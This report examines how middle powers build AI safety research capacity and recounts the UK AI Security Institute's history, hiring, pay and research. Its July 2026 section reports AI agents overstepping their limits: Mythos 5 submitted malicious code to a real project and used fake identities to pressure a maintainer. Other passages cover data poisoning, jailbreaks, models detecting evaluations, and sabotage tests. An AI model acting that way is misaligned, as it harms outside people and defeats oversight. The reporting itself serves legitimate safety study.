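# Building independent AI safety research capacity outside the leading AI nations

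## What is independent AI safety research capacity, and why would a middle power want it?

Independent AI safety research capacity is a country's ability to find out how dangerous AI systems are, and how to make them safer, without leaving that work to the companies that build them. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable systems and employ many of the people who test them, but the systems affect people in other countries too. Since 2023, several other governments have set up public bodies and hired researchers to do some of the testing themselves.

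The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The cutoff is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes models up to a year behind the state of the art. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) use the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The number of operations is easier to measure than a model's abilities, but it is only a rough proxy for them.

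Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Evaluation research measures what models can do and how they behave, including dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Verification is the related work of checking whether a claim about a model is true, for instance through an audit. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests models and does or funds safety research. The United Kingdom set up the first one, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and other governments copied it.

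### Which countries count as middle powers

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. The Carnegie Endowment places middle powers between the countries that mainly set the world's rules and those that only follow them. The label is therefore relative. If the United States and China are the top powers, it could cover most of the rest of the G20. Harvard's Belfer Center adds that these countries do not form a coherent bloc and work through coalitions that change from issue to issue. As a result, there is often no one who can act on proposals addressed to "the middle powers" as a group.

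In AI, "middle power" usually means a country or bloc, other than the United States and China, with enough money, institutions and talent to affect how the technology develops or spreads. Schwab and colleagues instead apply the term to places that host no frontier developer but still have influence as markets or rule-makers. This definition includes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers in the sample. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models, though with less computing power than California's threshold.

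The United Kingdom is hard to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Schwab and colleagues still count it as a middle power, and the best reason for doing so is that Google owns DeepMind, so an American company under American law makes the final decisions about what it trains and releases. DeepMind's British base still has some value to the UK. A reader commenting on an essay from the research group Forethought pointed out that DeepMind remains a UK-registered company, and suggested a government takeover as a "nuclear option". More practically, London has a pool of experienced frontier researchers that few other middle powers can match, which is a reason to be cautious about treating British experience as a template.

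### What capacity consists of

Research capacity has five parts: people, computing power, access to models, a mandate with secure funding, and a supply of trainees. A country can have plenty of one and still lack another.

Recruiting senior researchers and training new ones are closely linked. MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They were short of senior researchers able to supervise junior ones, and the shortage made them extremely selective, which kept promising candidates out. AI automation was making this worse by raising the standard that human contributions had to meet. If that holds for national programmes, a government that pays only for doctoral places may end up with too few supervisors for its students. The interviews covered organisations already in the field, though, and a new institute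 in Seoul or Ottawa might run short of something else first. Governments commonly recruit senior researchers through research chairs (funded university posts, often with money for a team) and return grants (money for researchers abroad who move back home).

Most countries depend on American suppliers for computing power. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robotics, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that this leaves the project exposed to US jurisdiction. Safety research needs the same kind of hardware, though far less of it.

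Access to models comes in two main forms. Developers can grant pre-deployment access, permission to test a model before its release. They can also publish a model's parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone with enough computing power can run and study without permission. Researchers also depend on AI as a research tool, though this is less obvious. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about middle powers, told the interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026 that researchers lured from American labs to Europe would work much more slowly without American coding agents such as Codex or Claude Code. He was discussing an attempt to build a frontier model, but safety researchers also write a lot of code.

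An evaluation body's mandate determines what it may test and what happens afterwards. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, almost none of these bodies had the power to act on their findings.

### Independent of whom?

Developers have reasons to overstate how well their own models perform. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this case and another in which Meta submitted a specially tuned Llama 4 model to a public leaderboard. It also cites research in which outside testers often got substantially lower scores than developers had reported.

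Outside testing does not guarantee independence from companies, because the companies usually set its terms. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embedding" independent evaluators in their labs with privileges like those of employees, which should give the evaluators much better access. But *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that disputes over publishing findings have already begun, and that the practice still depends on the goodwill of a few firms.

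A government institute has some independence from AI companies, but it answers to a minister. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the UK AISI's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, moving from broad AI safety towards national security.

Decisions by the leading nations can also disrupt safety research elsewhere. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the US government lifted the controls. A foreign institute halfway through a study of either model would have had to stop, however good its relations with the company. Brookings also describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Under the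 draft, recipients could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also apply to a joint institute set up by, say, Japan and Germany. The draft is undated, and Reuters could not establish whether officials would ever send it.

### How to tell whether the work is credible

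Publishing methods is the easiest test to pass. The UK AISI releases evaluation reports and its testing software, Inspect, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the institute's accountability as adequate on that basis.

Results that others can reproduce are harder to deliver. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades AI companies partly on this. It gave Anthropic 50% for third-party replication of safeguard tests, because the company promised to release materials but did not require anyone to repeat the tests. The same standard could apply to a national institute, but meeting it would not be enough. Frontier models can detect that they are being evaluated, with up to 80% accuracy according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, and adjust their behaviour. Two teams could therefore reproduce each other's results and both be wrong about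 how the model acts in normal use.

Credible findings should also lead developers to change something. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether this happens, and the law does little to encourage it. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the jurisdictions they sampled, only the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Elsewhere, a developer can receive a worrying report and take no action.

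The best test of whether a body is free to publish bad news is whether it has ever done so. In July 2026 the UK AISI published findings that reflected badly on itself as well as on the models. It disclosed nineteen events, across ten of its own test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

### Where AI safety researchers work

There is no good census of AI safety researchers by country. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, publishes the closest substitute, a count of articles by country. It credits an article to a country if at least one author works at an organisation there.

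| Country | AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all | Highly cited articles | Share of highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 1,643 | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 916 | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 264 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 313 | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 100 | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 209 | 4% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 230 | 4% |

France, Italy and Japan complete the top ten. The eight countries in it other than the United States and China produced about 13,200 articles in total, more than the United States, although articles with authors in several countries are counted more than once. Quality does not look like the obvious problem either, since roughly one in five Australian articles is highly cited, compared with one in seven American ones. But middle powers have few organisations where this research is concentrated. The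 Technical University of Munich is the only middle-power organisation among the ten most prolific, and Singapore's Nanyang Technological University is the only one among the ten with the most highly cited work.

These figures are less reliable than they look. As ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains, the project uses a very broad definition of AI safety and a machine-learning classifier that sometimes includes irrelevant articles. It covers only work with English titles and abstracts, and some records don't list where the authors work. The earlier release listed American authors on 30% of about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or some 13,500. Moving the window forward a year should have raised that number, since American output was growing, but it fell to 11,829. Most likely the classifier or the affiliation data changed, so the drop from 30% to 21% is poor evidence of American decline.

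Definitions affect the counts even more. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted only papers accepted by leading machine-learning and ethics conferences, and found 34 on AI safety in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Its total for those six years is around 2,200, whereas ETO's percentages imply about 56,000 articles for 2019 to 2024. Nobody knows how many of Germany's 2,588 articles an alignment specialist would recognise as alignment research. Both sources count publications, so they include someone who wrote one relevant paper in 2021 but miss a full-time government tester who publishes nothing.

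### The case for building capacity

The fullest recent statement of the case is Astralis Foundation's call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which offered around $10 million in 2026, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how middle powers can help make AI safe. Astralis forecasts that AI systems able to automate AI research will probably exist within a decade, and that the first will almost certainly come from the United States or China. It argues that if AI then does most cognitive work, a country without reliable access to the best models cannot count on a relevant economy, working security services or real sovereignty. In its view, middle powers still have leverage, including their place in the chip supply chain, their capital, their diplomats and their talent.

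Independent testing is the most direct use of that talent. Middle powers already do some related work. Staff from the UK AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, form the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert assessment of AI's risks.

Astralis also wants neutral parties to verify agreements. If Washington and Beijing ever accepted limits on AI, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would trust the other's inspectors. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) makes a theoretical case for this role, arguing that AI systems will remain opaque and that technically capable middle powers can therefore mediate and certify. Neutral parties may be harder to find than skilled ones, since Japan, South Korea and the EU have all signed up to Pax Silica and China might reasonably object to them as referees.

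A third reason is bargaining, which doesn't depend on a treaty. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several. All four involve judging models built by others. Even a country that aligns fully with one superpower, perhaps through a partnership with Google DeepMind or DeepSeek like those Chatham House mentions, needs its own staff who can tell whether the model is as good and as safe as the seller claims.

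Of the reasons to build this capacity, meeting local needs may win support most easily. Schwab and colleagues observe that much national AI policy is about skills, computing power and performance in local languages. A Californian developer is unlikely to prioritize testing how a model behaves in Yoruba.

Astralis goes further and claims that AI is more likely to be safe if a wider range of democratic countries shapes it. Its evidence is three examples: the EU's AI Act, the British institute, and the research priorities that Singapore got American and Chinese scientists to discuss together. These show that middle powers can produce rules, institutions and meetings, but not that AI became safer as a result.

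### Leicht's critique and the replies

Leicht, the best-known critic of safety work in middle powers, is also an adviser on the Astralis call. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht argues that safety advocates have treated these countries mainly as a way to change what American and Chinese developers do. These advocates have pushed for laws with effects abroad, lobbied governments to press Washington, and collected signatures for treaties.

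He thinks this strategy fails to achieve its own goal. If a European rule became burdensome, a frontier developer could get the US government to push back. International law cannot bind a great power that refuses it. Regulation that reaches across borders worked best when few politicians were paying attention, and many now pay attention to AI. He also thinks the strategy does damage by letting opponents in the United States brand AI safety as a European import and by asking middle-power governments to use their scarce influence on the world's behalf.

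Leicht wants advocates to serve national interests instead, and he gives safety reasons. Criminals and terrorists may use AI against rich, poorly prepared countries first. A government that cannot tax American AI companies has few options if they displace its workers. Countries that feel cornered might start conflicts or cut off chip supplies. He therefore argues that helping governments write sensible AI strategies is itself safety work, even if it makes them less interested in regulating frontier models. He wants funders and mentorship programmes to support people who would like to help their own countries but currently drift into US-focused work. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that the middle powers' opportunity lies in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

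He argues against regulation and treaties, but little of his argument counts against research capacity. An institute that tells its own government which models help criminals, and how to defend against them, fits his programme well, unlike one whose main purpose is to restrain Californian companies. Much therefore depends on how a country describes the job to the researchers it recruits.

Anthonio Oladimeji, who works on AI policy in Nigeria, agrees that talk of existential risk gets little response from officials there, while economic sovereignty gets their attention at once. But he rejects the choice between national interest and global safety. He argues that a policymaker who understands misuse and failures of oversight protects Nigerians better and can contribute more to international negotiations. He also objects that Leicht is writing for countries that already have a say, while Nigeria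 is still trying to get one.

Others put more faith in leverage. Forethought's essay proposes that middle powers help the United States compete with China in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI, while maintaining a credible threat to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if Washington refuses. This plan uses leverage in the national interest, so its disagreement with Leicht is more about what is feasible than about what middle powers should want. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises a later Leicht essay on the cost of a frontier lab outside the United States, but worries that it could unintentionally become an argument for doing nothing. Gabriel Alfour, who co-wrote the plan for stopping superintelligence that Leicht singles out for criticism, partly agrees with him and now finds it hardly conceivable that one country could lead such an effort alone.

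Schwab and colleagues checked the dispute against the provisions middle powers have adopted. Only 22% of the provisions they mapped are in binding law, which is roughly what Leicht would predict. But when these governments do address the models themselves, they mostly build the means to observe them rather than set duties for developers. Many middle powers have thus already chosen research capacity, perhaps because it was the only option nobody in Washington would oppose.

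## How did the United Kingdom build its AI Security Institute?

The UK AISI is the best test so far of whether a government can recruit AI safety researchers quickly. It set out to hire people from AI companies and leading universities. In June 2023, the department responsible for AI employed one researcher with experience in frontier AI. By February 2024, the institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing companies' models before release.

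### From one researcher to a permanent institute

The government first announced the body in April 2023 as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100m of funding, according to Computer Weekly. That month Nitarshan Rajkumar paused a PhD to join the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rajkumar, who had three years' experience, was still the department's only frontier AI researcher when Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June.

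Hogarth tracked progress by adding up the research team's years of experience in frontier AI. The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as the body was by then called, gave a total of over 50 years after 11 weeks. Seven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported 150. The measure is hard to interpret, since one veteran can add as much as several juniors. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported 168 years for January, along with a headcount of 23 technical researchers. If both figures cover the same people, they averaged about seven years each, which is a lot for such a young field.

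The team also had a deadline, because Britain was hosting the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and the taskforce had promised live demonstrations of AI risks for the opening day. At the summit, nine leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. A week before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced that the taskforce would become a longer-term AI Safety Institute. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

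| Date | Step | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Government announces the taskforce | – |
| June 2023 | Hogarth arrives; the department has one frontier researcher | 2 |
| September 2023 | Research team passes 50 years of combined experience | 3 |
| November 2023 | First public demonstrations, at Bletchley Park | 2 |
| February 2024 | 23 technical researchers; pre-deployment testing under way | 3 |
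| May 2024 | First published results of model tests | 3 |
| October 2024 | Call for outside research, with grants of up to £200,000 | 5 |
| July 2025 | Launch of the Alignment Project | 9 |
| October 2025 | Data-poisoning study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute | 3 |
| November 2025 | First results from alignment tests of Claude models | 1 |
| April 2026 | Full alignment evaluation paper | 5 |
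| July 2026 | AI agents act against real targets during a test | 3 |

The institute went from a single researcher to pre-deployment testing in about eight months, and to published results in eleven. The first results were fairly modest. They came from April 2024 tests of models that were already public, and the main finding on safeguards was that even basic "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) could defeat them. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) also mentions testing one frontier model before deployment, but gives no results.

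Alignment research took much longer. Hogarth wrote in February 2024 that the institute wanted to move beyond evaluations into foundational safety research. The Alignment Project, an international fund that pays outside researchers to work on alignment, followed 17 months later. Canada, Anthropic and other partners support it. The AI Security Institute says the project's grant funding exceeds £15m but does not show what the grants have produced. A country that copies the British timetable should probably expect useful evaluations in the first year and alignment research later.

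### Whom it hired, and how

The early team included people who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and the safety organisations Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, joined in October 2023. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping a post at Oxford, and David Krueger came from Cambridge for the run-up to the summit. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist with long-standing ties to DeepMind, joined in early 2024.

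Geoffrey Irving was the recruit who mattered most to the institute's reputation. Irving had led a safety team at Google DeepMind and was known for "debate", a proposed method for aligning AI systems more capable than people. In July 2023, a potential recruit told Hogarth's team that it might get some good people but perhaps never someone like Irving. Five months later, Irving left DeepMind to join. As Irving recounts in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), the official start date was April 2024, two months after Hogarth had announced the appointment.

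Hogarth said the taskforce's hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. The taskforce couldn't match companies' pay, so it emphasized its mission, especially the chance to join the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate frontier models. On a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth found that researchers there had also been urging their contacts to join.

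Much of the early speed came from borrowed staff and outside organisations. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang came on secondment from their non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to develop social evaluations. ARC Evals worked on the risks of autonomous models, and Trail of Bits worked on cybersecurity. The taskforce had 11 partner organisations by the end of October 2023, and the institute had more than 20 by February 2024. This was sensible with a summit approaching, but the permanent staff could not have produced as much alone.

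The AI Security Institute says applicants now normally submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments, and have two to four interviews. For technical jobs, it can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, but security vetting is more restrictive. The two more common levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every job needs vetting, but a researcher arriving from abroad may have to wait to do some of the most sensitive work. The institute's progress reports show how fast the team grew but not how long an average hire took.

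### Pay and authority

The institute pays technical staff a base salary plus a "technical allowance", which goes into their ordinary pay. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, a job advertisement from July 2026, lists five levels:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
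| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The base salary best indicates what an ordinary civil servant in the same grade would earn. The allowance adds between 63% and 101% to it, which puts the job outside the government's standard pay framework for digital staff. The employer also makes a pension contribution of 28.97% of the base salary, or about £21,600 a year at the top two levels. These are 2026 rates, so they don't show what the first recruits were paid.

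Nobody has tested whether a smaller allowance would have worked. In *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026), a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Broderick McDonald and two co-authors urge Canada to copy the enhanced pay scale. They argue that it only has to narrow the gap with private salaries, because public service has its own appeal. The British experience fits that view, though the people who joined in 2023 were by definition those most willing to accept lower pay.

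The taskforce called itself a start-up inside government, but it followed the same Treasury spending controls and conflict-of-interest rules as the rest of its department. It stood out for its access to the top of government. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The taskforce's first director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's private office, and its advisory board included a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A new institute with the same budget but three levels down in a ministry would have found it harder to get senior officials' attention, and probably harder to recruit.

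In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government abolished the department and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models, and asked for assurances that the institute would keep its momentum. Despite its new position close to the prime minister, the institute has been slow to answer Parliament. The Business and Trade Committee complained to the institute's director that it had not confirmed a July request for a meeting for almost two months, and that the date then offered fell in a recess.

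### Money and staff numbers

According to official figures, the institute had one "technical researcher" in June 2023, 23 in February 2024 and more than 30 in May 2024. Hogarth's target was 50 to 60 by the end of 2024. By mid-2026 the institute was reporting more than 100 "technical staff". That category may include engineers whom Hogarth would have left out, so some of the growth could reflect the change of label. If the two definitions are close, the team has at least tripled since May 2024.

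The budget is harder to follow year by year because the £100m announced in April 2023 was a starting sum with no annual breakdown. By mid-2026 the institute had £66m per financial year, plus priority access to over £1.5bn of public computing power. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced another £120m in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury listed this as a single sum, so it can't be added directly to the annual budget, but it equals nearly two years of funding at the existing rate.

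### Who left

Neither the progress reports nor the careers page gives a turnover rate or a typical contract length. The taskforce's first report refers to appointees' terms "coming to an end", which suggests at least some early contracts were fixed-term. The other public evidence concerns a few well-known people.

The reports up to February 2024 list six of them as senior research recruits: Gal, Krueger, Leung, Irving, Summerfield and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI. Krueger returned to academia and advocacy after six months. The taskforce announced Chowdhury's appointment in October 2023, but by February she and the institute had agreed to collaborate in other ways, partly to make time for other projects. By November 2026 the careers page listed Gal and Irving as former staff.

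Irving called the job a favourite but left after about two years to move back to the Bay Area for family reasons. By June 2026, when Reed interviewed Irving, the former chief scientist had cofounded Resolution, a non-profit doing alignment research. In September 2026, Leung gave up full-time roles as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) cites personal circumstances and says Leung would also take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Of the six, only Summerfield still held a full research leadership role at the last official mention, in mid-2026.

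That is heavy turnover at the top in under three years, though six people are weak evidence about turnover among the other hundred. None of the announced moves was to a frontier AI company. Britain has lost a senior researcher in Irving, but he remains in alignment research at Resolution.

The directors have changed too. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont had replaced Ilott. By November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). In October 2026 the institute was inviting interest in research director posts and advertising for a workstream lead on its alignment team. MATS found that senior researchers are the scarcest people in the field, and the institute evidently has to keep recruiting new ones.

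### Has anyone used the research?

The AI Security Institute studied data poisoning with the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In a data-poisoning attack, someone plants doctored text where an AI company is likely to collect training data, so that the finished model misbehaves when it encounters a chosen trigger. They found that these attacks may be easier than researchers had believed, because the number of documents an attacker needs hardly rises with the size of the model. A bigger training set therefore gives less protection than one would hope. Any developer that trains on text from the open web can use this result.

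A second strand examines alignment directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed instance. One of the models was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, so the institute was working early enough for its findings to be useful to Anthropic. The institute acknowledges that the negative result is limited because its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

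The institute also ran large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people and published the results in *Science*. Its comparison of open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks may be more useful to other middle powers. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government can use estimates of this gap to judge how soon a dangerous ability will be available to anyone with enough hardware.

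The institute has a respectable record for a three-year-old body. Developers give it unreleased models, publish with it, and work with it on the security of their systems. There are few public cases of a company delaying or changing a release because of what the institute found. This may happen in private, but outsiders can't verify it.

### The July 2026 test

In July 2026, AI agents acted against real targets during a cyber evaluation. The incident is the best-documented case of the institute finding something important, and also its most embarrassing failure. In the most serious episode, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

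According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, the exercise consisted of 122 runs across seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The rate for Mythos 5 is high, but the set-up was unusual, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. Some runs also had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by the intended route. The institute doesn't think the faulty instructions fully explain the behaviour, since in other runs an agent had the information it needed and still overstepped.

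The behaviour began on 25 July, but security staff did not notice the unusual traffic until the morning of 28 July. Within about an hour, the team had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. It then reviewed all 122 runs, informed those affected and published an account in August. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and it caught the problem through general network security. It admits that it had accepted open internet access as a reasonable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It also says that in several cases an agent failed only because people outside the institute were vigilant.

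The institute has since promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. In August it was also arranging an outside review by METR, an evaluation non-profit. METR, formerly ARC Evals, was one of the taskforce's first partners in 2023, so it knows the work well but has prior ties to the institute.

In August the AI Security Institute could not say how far the agent believed its targets were fictional, and the results of its analysis so far were mixed. It was studying the incident as both an alignment and a cybersecurity problem, working with Anthropic and OpenAI, and auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. It cautioned that a few events under very specific conditions could not show how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

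Few organisations have the access to run such a test. The institute was open about what went wrong, which let the developers and other testers learn from it. For a country planning a similar body, the more practical lesson is to hire engineers who can contain capable agents before testing starts. The institute was advertising for such an engineer that month, with an application deadline nine days before the alarm.

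### What other countries lack

London already had Google DeepMind's researchers, and Oxford and Cambridge are close enough for an academic to keep a university post while working in government, as Gal did. Few governments could assemble a comparable group without asking most of its members to move to another country. Hogarth still wanted access to more talent than London offered, and in May 2024 he announced an office in San Francisco. The institute's 2026 careers page lists only British offices.

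The institute has had political backing from early on. The prime minister at the time wanted results before a summit, and ministers brought in a chair and a director who could get decisions made. The governing party and prime minister have since changed, but the latest chancellor has still increased the institute's funding. RUSI's commentators count this cross-party support among Britain's main strengths in AI. A country whose institute is tied to one minister's programme can't give recruits the same assurance that it will last.

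Relations with developers are probably the hardest condition to reproduce. Several large AI companies promised the taskforce early access to their models in June 2023, when it had almost no researchers. The team had no record to judge, so the companies were responding to the British government's standing and to the coming summit. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This access also helps the institute recruit, and its job advertisements promise it. A later entrant has to ask the same few companies for access when they already work with established testers, and it can no longer offer researchers a place on the first team of its kind.

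## What have other middle powers built?

Few governments have copied the UK AISI's large in-house team. Canada mostly pays university researchers, France and India coordinate existing institutions, and Japan and South Korea run small institutes inside larger public bodies.

| Country or bloc | Founded | Budget | Technical staff | Where the staff come from | Notable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
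| Canada | November 2024 | C$50m over five years, plus C$50m announced in June 2026 | – | University grants; National Research Council | 12 research projects funded in 2025 |
| Japan | February 2024 | ¥380m in one supplementary budget | 31 staff of all kinds | Posts shared with other public bodies; contractors | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) |
| South Korea | November 2024 | – | 6 | A state research institute hosts it | Tests of nationally funded models every six months |
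| Singapore | May 2024 | S$50m for its host centre, from 2022 | – | A university research centre | Audit of DeepSeek V4 Pro, by a group outside the institute |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | – | – | New hires and contractors | Code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| France | January 2025 | – | – | Teams at existing public bodies | – |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9m | – | – | – |
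| India | Announced January 2025 | – | – | Universities and research institutes | – |

A dash means the table is missing a figure, which may well be public. The budgets are hard to rank because Japan's is a single top-up and Singapore's covers a centre that also does work outside AI safety.

The EU AI Office is a regulator that enforces the AI Act, which gives it legal power over model developers that institutes elsewhere lack. France set up its institute, INESIA, without creating a new organisation. INESIA coordinates work at the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, a national testing laboratory and a government team of data experts. India's institute similarly assigns work to universities. Governments often give new duties to existing bodies. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies they mapped had mandates that predate general-purpose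 AI. Using an existing body saves a government from recruiting a new team, but the staff may keep their old priorities. Australia's institute is too new to judge.

### Canada pays university researchers

The Canadian AISI does its research in two ways, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage* (2026). It funds Canadian and foreign experts through CIFAR, a research organisation that also runs Canada's national AI chairs, and carries out projects for the government at the National Research Council.

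The 2024 federal budget gave the institute C$50m over five years. The national AI strategy of June 2026 also promised it C$50m (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). The department calls the second sum "additional", so the total is C$100m. The additional money is meant to pay for tracking emerging risks, more technical research and "transparency evaluations" of AI models, but the department gives no timetable for it.

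CIFAR's programme accounts for C$27m (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). It awarded its first ten grants in June 2025, seven months after the institute's launch. Each provides C$100,000 for one year and supports up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). If a project employs two, very little can be left for computing power. The topics range from misinformation to the safety of autonomous systems. One project studies the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions (CKPGToday, 2025, *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*) and is led by Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal deep learning pioneer and Turing Award winner.

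*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR had awarded C$2.4m to 12 projects by the end of 2025. The ten small grants make up C$1m of that, so the other two projects presumably shared about C$1.4m. At that pace, the programme would take about eleven years to spend its C$27m. A first year is usually slow, but a lack of money does not seem to be limiting the programme.

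In February 2026 CIFAR put C$1m into the UK AISI's Alignment Project to fund four Canadian researchers (CIFAR, 2026). Two of them, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, were already fellows of Amii, Edmonton's AI institute, and held national AI chairs (Amii, 2026). This brought the total to sixteen projects. CIFAR has since added eight more on social questions, including Indigenous data sovereignty, certifying AI for professional roles, and protecting democratic debate from persuasive but biased systems.

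The programme's co-directors had told Lowey that it would start with known and emerging risks and leave aside the longer-term possibility of AI threatening humanity's survival. The alignment grants therefore widened its scope, which Canada achieved by joining a British fund that already had a research agenda. Other small programmes could widen their scope in the same way.

Canada's approach started quickly because nobody had to change jobs, but a professor with a one-year grant, two postdocs and a teaching load cannot drop everything when a developer offers ten days with an unreleased model. The government seems aware of this weakness. Its October 2026 statement, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, pairs Canada's strengths in research with Britain's expertise in testing. The two governments will exchange information on frontier models,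 using intelligence channels for sensitive reports, but so far they have promised only to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Staff exchanges could help Canada a great deal, since a few months inside the UK AISI would give researchers experience that a grant can't provide.

Canada may also be able to run such tests at a C$95m secure computing facility that the National Research Council will help lead, although the department does not describe the facility as a safety project.

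### South Korea tests its own models

South Korea's government runs a competition in which national teams develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular uses. The Korean institute says it tests each of these models for performance and safety every six months, and that very few institutes repeat evaluations on a fixed schedule.

This avoids the problem of access, at least for domestic models. The UK AISI depends on the cooperation of American companies, but a government that pays for a model can make testing a condition of the funding. If the institute repeats its tests and keeps them reasonably constant, it can also see whether a team's models become safer as they become more capable, which a single evaluation cannot show.

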